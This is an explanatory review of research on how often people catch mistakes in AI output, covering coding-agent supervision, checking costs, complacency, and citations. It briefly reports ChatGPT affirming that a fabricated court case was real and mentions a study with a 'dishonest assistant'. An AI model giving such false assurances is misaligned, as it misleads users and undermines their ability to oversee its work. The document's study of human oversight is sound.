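Programmers still miss many errors, even though they can test an output by running it, which doctors and teachers usually can't do. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program reaches it, such as that a list isn't empty. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

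That is a catch rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which members of the public solved trick problems, gives almost the same d′. The programmers' higher catch rate therefore came with many more false alarms.

Supervising a coding agent, an AI system that edits files itself and can write a whole feature from one request, is a much bigger job than reading a single line. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how this supervision goes wrong. Their 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and could all write basic Python. Only seven called themselves advanced programmers, so the results are about people who can program, not professional software engineers.

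Each participant did six short tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious failure for another and code with a silent defect for the third. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed an automatic check, which exposed the obvious failures but not the silent defects. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

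One task was to add up a gym member's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the mistake. But testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the code would give the full charge as the total when the member should owe nothing.

Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. The researchers checked the messages, tests and edits in each case to see how far participants had got.

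| What participants did | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) | Both rounds (71 defects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it, including two cases without a targeted check | 10 | 18 | 28 |

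Laziness explains few of the 43 defects that participants failed to fix. They relied on the automatic check alone in only six cases. In another 23, they did check, but too generally to be likely to find anything, such as by rerunning an example that already worked or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

In five more cases, people tested for a plausible problem but not the actual one. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. Counting recognition as a catch would raise the catch rate from 39% to at least 42%.

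Some participants handed the checking to the agent as well. One said they "mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases", and another had the agent write tests and then ran them. This can work, but a person who doesn't know what the tests cover can't tell what they leave out. A participant on a task about merging tags noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, which the code was supposed to treat as the same. The code failed when the participant tried mixing them.

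### Feedback, confidence and visible failures

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done, and the catch rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second. The table shows that more people checked something relevant in the second round, although they didn't check more often. They were also more likely to recognise the defect once they had exposed it, doing so in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

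Shaw and Nave also found that people caught more errors when they got feedback. But everyone in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got feedback, so some of the improvement there may come from practice with the tasks and the software. The improvement may also be specific to tests. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions". A programmer who learns that last week's code had a bug wouldn't necessarily expect another one today.

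Feedback didn't make people's confidence more informative. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they failed to fix. In the second round, average confidence was 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they hadn't, a difference too small to be much use as a warning.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better: their ratings averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. It was most useful to compare each rating with that person's usual rating, since some people gave high ratings to everything. Participants who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that spending five more minutes on a task would be enough to find the defect.

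Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had done one correct task in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, but the 9% comes from six people, and the contrast would have been much weaker if two or three more of those defects had been fixed. Overall, participants caught 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure in the round and 40% after, so any benefit was brief.

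### When expertise helps

Knowing the subject helps when people can use that knowledge to decide what to test. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the trend makes sense because a person needs to know where such code tends to go wrong to think of an input that would expose the defect.

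Even so, which defect it was mattered more than the person's skill level. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time. In a room-booking task, the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, and only 1 of 12 people fixed it. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", which looks normal unless the reader considers what happens when one class starts exactly when another ends. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks.

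Expertise also helps when it gives people an answer of their own to compare with the AI's, because without one they can't notice a disagreement. This is the simplest explanation for why the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice about two-thirds of the time when they had already answered correctly. They also switched to the AI's answer in 64% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, so their resistance wasn't simply stubbornness.

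But people don't always use what they know. The Greek teachers only had to count the right answers, and the nursing students could assess some patients well until they saw a misleading prediction. Both groups needed a reason to rely on their own judgment, or at least to form it before looking at the AI's. More training in grading or nursing might not have helped them much. People may also decide that a closer look isn't worth the effort (see "Why are mistakes missed, and when do people check at all?").

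There is little sign that experience with AI, as distinct from expertise in the task, helps people catch its mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much people had used AI agents and how many defects they fixed. The Greek teachers who felt most confident with technology were, if anything, more willing to accept a harsh mark from an AI. Morey and colleagues write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Employers who assign checking to whoever uses AI most may therefore be choosing on the wrong basis.

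### What workplace records can and can't show

Workplace records can show how much checking people do, but not what share of the mistakes they catch, because nobody knows how many mistakes there were, as researchers do in an experiment with planted errors.

The most detailed records come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in. Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

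Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. But the share of changes that developers later reversed and the amount of fixing afterwards both stayed flat.

The flat reversal rate may mean that the lighter reviews were good enough, especially if the AI's code was better than what people had written before, but it is also consistent with worse checking. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers catch 40, and developers later notice and reverse 10 of the other 60. About 1% of the accepted changes get reversed. If reviewers then catch only 20, another 20 faulty changes get through, but the reversal rate stays at about 1% as long as nobody notices them. Silent defects might go unnoticed for months. If output doubles,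 a flat rate also means twice as many reversals.

Other companies' records also suggest that people look less closely at AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects and other code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. For pull requests that did show traces, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers made 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had made on changes in general in early 2024.

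These numbers are hard to interpret too. Comments per line can fall because changes have become longer, even if reviewers are just as careful, and He and colleagues did find that changes grew. Some of the code with no trace of AI was probably written by AI. A reviewer can also read carefully without commenting, or leave many comments about style and miss a bug.

Court filings have the opposite problem, because they mostly record failures. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a brief citing fake court decisions from ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and in 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the two had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants similarly asked the agent to check its own code.

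Cases like this prove that professionals sometimes miss serious errors even when their reputation is at stake, but they don't show how often. Lawyers who find an invented citation before filing delete it, so their catches leave no public record. A miss becomes public only if an opponent or judge notices it. An invented case is unusually easy to expose, since anyone who looks it up will find nothing. A real case that the AI has summarised wrongly is more likely to go unnoticed, because someone has to read the decision to see the problem. A rise in known cases could mean that lawyers are checking less, that more of them use AI or that judges have started to look.

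To measure how often its staff actually catch AI mistakes, an organisation would have to plant errors in their ordinary work or have experts recheck a random sample of the AI output they accepted and rejected.

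## Why are mistakes missed, and when do people check at all?

People miss an AI's mistake either because they don't check the answer or because they check it and don't find the mistake. A catch rate doesn't show which happened. For example, the catch rate is 20% if half of users check and 40% of their checks find the mistake, but it is also 20% if everyone checks and only 20% of the checks find it.

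Many participants in Møller and colleagues' study never checked the dishonest assistant's answers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, many participants missed the defect in the AI's code even though they had checked it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their review looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at doubt. Much of the evidence about why people don't check therefore comes indirectly, from how often they accepted wrong answers.

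### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and effort, while accepting an answer takes almost none. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh these costs against the benefits, so overreliance is often a choice and not an unavoidable flaw in how people think. They put the argument in words, but it is easy to turn into a formula. A check is worthwhile when

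$$p \times d \times L > C$$

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, a check finds 70% of errors and each error found saves $20. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.7 × $20, or $1.40, so it makes sense to spend $1.00 on one. If only 2% of answers are wrong, a check is worth $0.28, so it makes sense to spend $0.10 on one but not $1.00.

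| Error rate | Value of a check | Worth $1.00? | Worth $0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.40 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | $0.70 | No | Yes |
| 2% | $0.28 | No | Yes |

The two failures are linked because a check that rarely finds mistakes is rarely worth making. At a 10% error rate, a check that found only 20% of errors would be worth $0.40. The formula also leaves out the harm of wrongly rejecting correct answers, which makes a careless check worth even less.

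Users seldom know the error rate, and they don't do this arithmetic for everyday questions such as recipes. Whether they check depends on how likely an error seems, how much it seems to matter and how tedious the check looks.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people online. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI chose, while others also saw its route. The route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

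When people saw only the AI's choice, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones, which were easier to solve without help. Highlighting the route on the maze made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong answers with it on the largest ones, where it saved the most work. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than showing no route at all. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong answers, but only 15 people saw this version.

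People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This is the clearest evidence that they were choosing whether to check, since the mazes and the AI stayed the same. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get a route as well as an answer. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

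These experiments still don't distinguish people who never looked at the route from people who looked and missed the wall. A blue line reduces the effort of looking for an error and makes the error easier to find. The routes also exposed the AI's mistake every time, which a real model's explanation may not do.

### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of them thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. The survey also included an open question about whether, why and how people checked the AI's output. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes, including 117 who said they always did. Another 216 (24%) said they checked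 rarely or never.

Some people who didn't check said they never used AI for anything important, so a mistake would do little harm. Others thought errors were unlikely, some because they believed the AI had access to the whole internet. One said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." People who did check mentioned clients, company rules and the embarrassment of sharing something false.

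The 75% figure is the share of people who say they check answers at least sometimes, not the share of answers they check. Someone who looks up one answer in fifty can truthfully say that she checks sometimes, and people may exaggerate how often they check because it sounds responsible. Only 226 people (25%) mentioned comparing answers with other sources, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

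Office workers also describe checking as a large part of using AI. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who use it at work. They found that AI shifts critical thinking towards verifying information, fitting the AI's response into the work and overseeing the task. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These are self-reports too, and they don't show whether confidence in AI makes people think less or people who think less come to trust it more.

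In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour each, to see what people do as well as what they say. The participants worked on tasks they had already planned, and described what they were doing as they worked. They didn't know at first that the study was about verification.

Nine participants said they didn't trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful. Six noticed inaccuracies and left them in place, so people have not always missed the errors they don't correct. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of a model and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter", but wanted to check where a paper's data had come from because that was central to the task. The cost–benefit account predicts this behavior.

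Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. This can save effort, since much of what a researcher reads never ends up in a paper. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that these participants may never check. They also couldn't observe most quick decisions not to check, because people made them silently.

### Rare errors and repeated success

The formula implies that people should check less as models improve. Research on visual search suggests that people may also get worse at finding the errors that remain. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe's group attributed the extra misses to people needing more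 evidence before they reported a target, rather than to worse discrimination. This corresponds to a higher acceptance bias when people check AI answers.

This may not carry over to chatbots. People can spot a tool in a bag if they look hard enough, but they usually have to look up a date to find out that it's false. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept their AI at 80% accuracy, so they didn't test the effect of rarer errors.

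If people do adjust their checking to the error rate, they can miss more mistakes with a better model. In the example above, a user who checks every answer from a model with a 10% error rate still misses 30% of the errors, so 3 wrong answers in 100 get past her. If the error rate falls to 5%, a $1.00 check is no longer worthwhile, and if she stops checking, 5 in 100 get past her. She is still better off, because her average cost per answer, including checks and mistakes, falls from $1.60 to $1.00. But anyone who relies on her work without sharing the cost of checking it is worse off.

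People also become less careful after an AI has been right a few times, which researchers call complacency. Some of the people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they checked answers at first but did so less as their trust grew. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched one academic look up a chatbot's quotation because she had received inaccurate ones before. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the source and accepted it as correct. She didn't check the next two quotations or go back to an earlier one. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also seemed to be less careful after a single correct task (see "Do professionals and people supervising AI agents catch more?").

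It is reasonable to trust a tool more when it keeps being right, but a short run of right answers is weak evidence that it is reliable. A model that gets 10% of its answers wrong at random will still get ten in a row right about 35% of the time. Once a user stops checking, the mistakes she misses look just like right answers, so her trust can keep growing even if the model gets worse.

### Fluent answers

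Users rarely know how often a model is wrong, so they tend to judge an answer by how it reads. This is unreliable because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, made-up answers can be as fluent, confident and coherent as correct ones. Le and Kunz (2026), who study service workers, argue that fluent output gives employees a false sense of security, so they stop double-checking.

Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. This doesn't show that a well-written paragraph stops people from checking it, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw signs of this. Chatbots often began by paraphrasing the participant's question, which made the whole answer seem relevant even when the rest of it wasn't. They also listed sources with promising titles that didn't support the claims. One participant was reassured just by seeing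 references in an academic format.

Awkward writing led some participants to consult other sources. One went back to a paper because the summary didn't sound like its authors, and another gave up on a wordy answer and turned to Google.

In the American survey, 99 people (11%) said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This saves effort, but Kelley and colleagues warn that people who use this rule may skip checking when an answer contains only mistakes that are hard to spot.

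### Who bears the loss

People have less reason to check when someone else will pay for the mistake. Suppose a client bears $15 of the $20 loss in the example, and the employee who used the AI bears only $5. At a 10% error rate, a check is still worth $1.40 overall but only $0.35 to the employee. She has no selfish reason to spend $1.00 on it unless her employer or the client holds her responsible.

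Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 service employees, to test how accountability affects "AI complacency". They use the term to mean deliberately not checking an AI's output even when it contains errors, and they conclude that it comes mainly from a lack of accountability for monitoring that output. People who were less accountable for monitoring were more likely to confirm false output, especially when tasks were complex or workloads were heavy. Complacency was less likely to lead people to act on errors when they were accountable for results.

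The experiments varied accountability and features of the work, such as its complexity. They are good evidence that accountability matters, but they don't show that it matters more than the error rate or the effort of checking. One outcome was people's willingness to oversee AI output, which differs from how many errors they catch.

Workers describe a similar effect. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria said they checked AI output before using or sharing it, especially when they were accountable to someone outside the business. Missing sources bothered them most when they thought they would have to justify a claim.

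Without that pressure, people may leave the checking to whoever receives the output. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) said that AI had moved work downstream rather than removing it. One complained about colleagues who send AI-generated documents with a request to verify them: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" This is inefficient, because ten recipients may each have to make a check that the sender could have made once.

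Calling AI systems "employees" may make it even less clear who is responsible for mistakes. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports research in which people were more likely to blame AI systems with that label for mistakes at work.

Blanchard and colleagues focus on "organization-backed" advisors, which are AI tools that an organization provides, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. People use them to get something done, not to assess their accuracy, and a company that promotes its chatbot as reliable encourages customers to assume that someone has already checked the answers. Few studies have looked at these advisors directly, so it isn't known whether a company's name makes people check less.

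In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the customer could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. Liability gives the airline a reason to prevent such errors, which probably takes less work than having every customer check for them.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides the best record of who checks. In the study, 199 people received six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button to search the web or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

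Most people either visited a website other than an AI tool on all six questions (82 people) or never visited one (63 people). Whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference to whether they looked elsewhere. So most people seemed to act out of habit rather than pick out the answers that needed checking.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterward. Some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had looked something up and found a mistake.

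On average, participants visited a non-AI website for about 55% of the questions. People probably check chatbot answers much less in daily life, because these participants had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, and every answer had a search button below it. Click rates on citations give a better idea of ordinary behaviour (see "Do citations and source passages help?").

Even with this much checking, people who opened more non-AI pages weren't more accurate, partly because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. One was which animals, other than primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many websites credit Asian elephants, which passed a similar test in 2006. When the chatbot's answer was elephants, someone who looked it up could easily find a page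 with the same answer. Many participants said they decided by looking for agreement between sources, which fails when the sources contain the same mistake as the chatbot's answer.

People who generally consulted other AI tools more also got more answers right. But they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so differences between the people, rather than the tools, may explain the higher scores.

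The chatbot's tone also affected what people did with conflicting information. About half of the participants saw a warm version of each answer, with emojis and an opening that praised the question. They were about as likely to check as people who saw a neutral version, but the warm tone roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, after adjusting for factors such as trust. That estimate is imprecise, though, and the tone had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

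Checks also failed for more mundane reasons among the academics Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed. Some links were broken or led to the wrong page. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from the chatbot's answer, and got no results because the paper used only "mind perception". Others gave up looking for a claim because the chatbot had reworded it. Another participant rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The chatbots only occasionally showed where in a source a claim came from, in one case by giving the page number of a quotation in an uploaded paper.

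## Do citations and source passages help?

People catch more AI mistakes when they read the sources, but they seldom do. In one experiment, putting links under a chatbot's bare answer raised the catch rate from 22% to 32%. In another, people who looked at a few relevant paragraphs from the source caught about 80% of the errors. But people who see an AI summary on Google click one of its sources only about 1% of the time.

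A citation can affect people in two ways. If they read the source, they may find out whether the answer is right. This evidence effect should improve discrimination. A citation can also make an answer look well researched to people who never open the source. This badge effect should increase acceptance bias by making people accept more answers, right or wrong.

### Links under a chatbot's answer

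In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 adults in the United States eight questions each, all with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned whether they had been right.

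The 2024 version of ChatGPT wrote the answers and explanations, and the search engine Perplexity, also from 2024, supplied the links. All the links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, so someone who opened a link under a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the truth. That isn't always the case with a real chatbot.

There were only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. The last two columns show d′ and c, calculated from the pooled rates.

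| What came with Theta's answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links only | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative numbers mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right without help, so the right answer usually sounded less plausible than the wrong one.

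Links alone improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by about half a point and hardly changed how readily they accepted answers overall, as you would expect if people used the links as evidence. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. Participants rated how well Theta justified itself at 5.5 out of 7 whether it was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit for catching errors.

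Links alone may not be the best design for every chatbot, because people were most likely to accept a right answer when they got both an explanation and links. With half of the answers wrong, links alone led to slightly more right decisions overall (53%, against 51% with both). If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would make the right decision 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone, but they would miss more of the errors with both.

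Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is about half. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. The contradictions came from only three questions, and the errors on those questions may have been easier to catch anyway. Even so, about 70% of people accepted an answer that a careful reader could have rejected without opening a link (see "Does showing the reasoning help?").

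Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one in each of the four answers that had them. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no links. Opening a source increased the time spent on a question from 1.1 minutes to 2.1.

People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in general. More surprisingly, they still missed 63% of wrong answers after clicking on an accurate source. A click doesn't show that someone found the relevant sentence, or even looked for it. Each link led to a whole web page, and the fact that settled the question could be anywhere on it.

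Kim and colleagues had also watched 16 people use ChatGPT. When asked about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then opened the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. People in these sessions opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment, perhaps because a researcher was watching. Some still accepted a wrong answer after checking.

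### Passages instead of whole documents

If finding the right sentence is the hard part of checking, a system can find it for the user. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested this on 162 people in the United States. The participants checked a table of facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place, what technology the scientists used and what they found. About 30% of the entries were wrong. For example, one entry gave Alberta, Canada, as the location of a study of capercaillie (a large grouse) in Scotland.

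One group got the full article. A second got the three paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer, as ranked by a standard search method. The third got an explanation written by an AI. Irons and colleagues reported speed, accuracy and acceptance. The catch and false alarm rates below follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures, given that 30% of the entries were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
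|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per entry | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but there was a large difference in how often people caught errors. People with AI explanations missed more than half of them.

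The three groups told correct entries from incorrect ones about equally well, with a signal detection d′ of 1.8 to 2.0. They differed in how readily they accepted an entry. The bias towards accepting was about 0.1 with passages, 0.3 with the full article and 1.2 with the AI explanation. People with passages judged about as well as people with the full article, in 28% less time and with less bias towards accepting.

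Whether source passages are worth including depends on how much harm an error would do. On 100 entries, people with passages would take roughly 13 minutes longer than people with AI explanations. They would let through about 12 fewer errors but reject about 10 more correct entries.

The comparison is a bit unfair to AI explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. An AI instructed to find faults might do better (see "Does a second AI help people judge the first?").

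Accuracy also depended on the type of entry. All three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, such as the threats to a species, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. People with passages accepted fewer of the lists and summaries than people with the full article did.

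A likely reason is that three paragraphs can show where a study took place but may leave out one of four threats. The reader then can't tell whether the AI invented the fourth threat or the search missed the paragraph that mentions it. Rejecting the entry is reasonable, but it produces false alarms. Linking each passage to its place in the full article would let people read further when the passage isn't enough.

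These catch rates are much higher than Kim and colleagues', but the tasks were very different. Participants knew they were there to find errors, and Irons and colleagues dropped data from anyone who hadn't opened the supporting material for most entries. The results therefore show how well people do once they have the evidence in front of them, but not how many people would look at it.

The evidence shown with an answer can also be a calculation. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop. When a user points at a number in its answer, a panel shows which visitors the chatbot counted and how it calculated the number. In an experiment with 90 people and 10 claims, four of them wrong, participants who saw these panels rated the wrong claims as less accurate than did those who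 saw computer code or no evidence. But the system also marked the wrong claims in red, although a chatbot that could detect its wrong claims could correct them instead. It therefore isn't clear whether the evidence or the red marking made the difference.

### How often people open a source

The Pew Research Center has the best record of what people do when nobody has given them a task. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses browsing data that 900 US adults let researchers record in March 2025. They visited Google search pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its results. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with one.

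They also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits to pages with a summary compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. These gaps remained when Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the search's wording and differences between users, but the records can't prove that the summary caused them.

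The 1% figure only approximates the share of summaries that people checked. Some people who clicked on ordinary results may have been checking the summary, and Chapekis and colleagues could match clicks to only the first three cited sources. Many searches also don't need a check, because the answer is obvious or doesn't matter much. But even if every click on an ordinary result was a check, people checked fewer than one summary in ten by clicking.

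People open sources more often in experiments, though still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. For every chatbot, the students pointed at or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots whose references were poor. The group was tiny and the chatbots date from July 2025, so the ranking of the nine isn't very useful.

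In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions of their own. Those who got citations saw them as numbers and had to point at a number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. More than half never did.

People's own accounts of their habits are much more flattering. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 regular users of AI chatbots in the United States. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, and looking at the AI's sources was among the most common methods they named. In interviews with eight other users, one admitted that they probably wouldn't do this in a rush. Several preferred designs that showed the relevant excerpt, so they wouldn't have to hunt for it.

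### What an unread citation does

Most citations go unread, so their effect on people who don't read them matters a lot. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed described that effect, saying that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied how references affect trust among 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read AI-written search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, then rated how accurate, believable, complete and trustworthy the answers were. People trusted answers with references more and were more willing to share them. Broken or made-up references had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

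References also led people to click more and spend more time on the answers. So links can encourage some people to check an answer and discourage others.

Ding and colleagues got a similar result with irrelevant citations, which they took at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with these citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant citations. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

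When people did look at a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 versus 7.73 out of 10). Trust may not have fallen well below that level because an irrelevant source makes the citation useless but doesn't show that the answer is false. People who were already doubtful were also more likely to look, so we can't tell from these ratings how much looking changed anyone's mind.

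Warren and colleagues found a weaker effect, or none, when they showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer with source icons, a sign of how confident the chatbot was, both or neither. Participants couldn't open the sources, so the icons could influence them only by being visible. The designs made little difference to how accurate people thought the answer was, and often none compared with showing no icons. This may be compatible with Li and Aral's result, because a sample of thousands can detect a very small effect.

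More worryingly, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones, at 3.63 versus 3.78 out of 5. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a physics solution that multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

Law and colleagues' work suggests that almost anything technical can reassure people. In an experiment where all the claims were right, people rated the claims' accuracy on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rating was 0.93 with no support, 2.55 with the readable panels and 2.44 with computer code. More than half of the people who saw the code were beginner programmers or had never programmed, and they didn't report understanding the analysis much better than people who saw no support. Some of the reassurance was justified, though, because the code came with its printed results, where people could look for the number.

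These experiments all measured trust or belief, not how many errors people accepted. Kim and colleagues' data come closest to testing decisions. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. But people who didn't open the links accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 80% when there were no links. So there is good evidence that unread citations make people feel surer, but not that they make people miss more errors.

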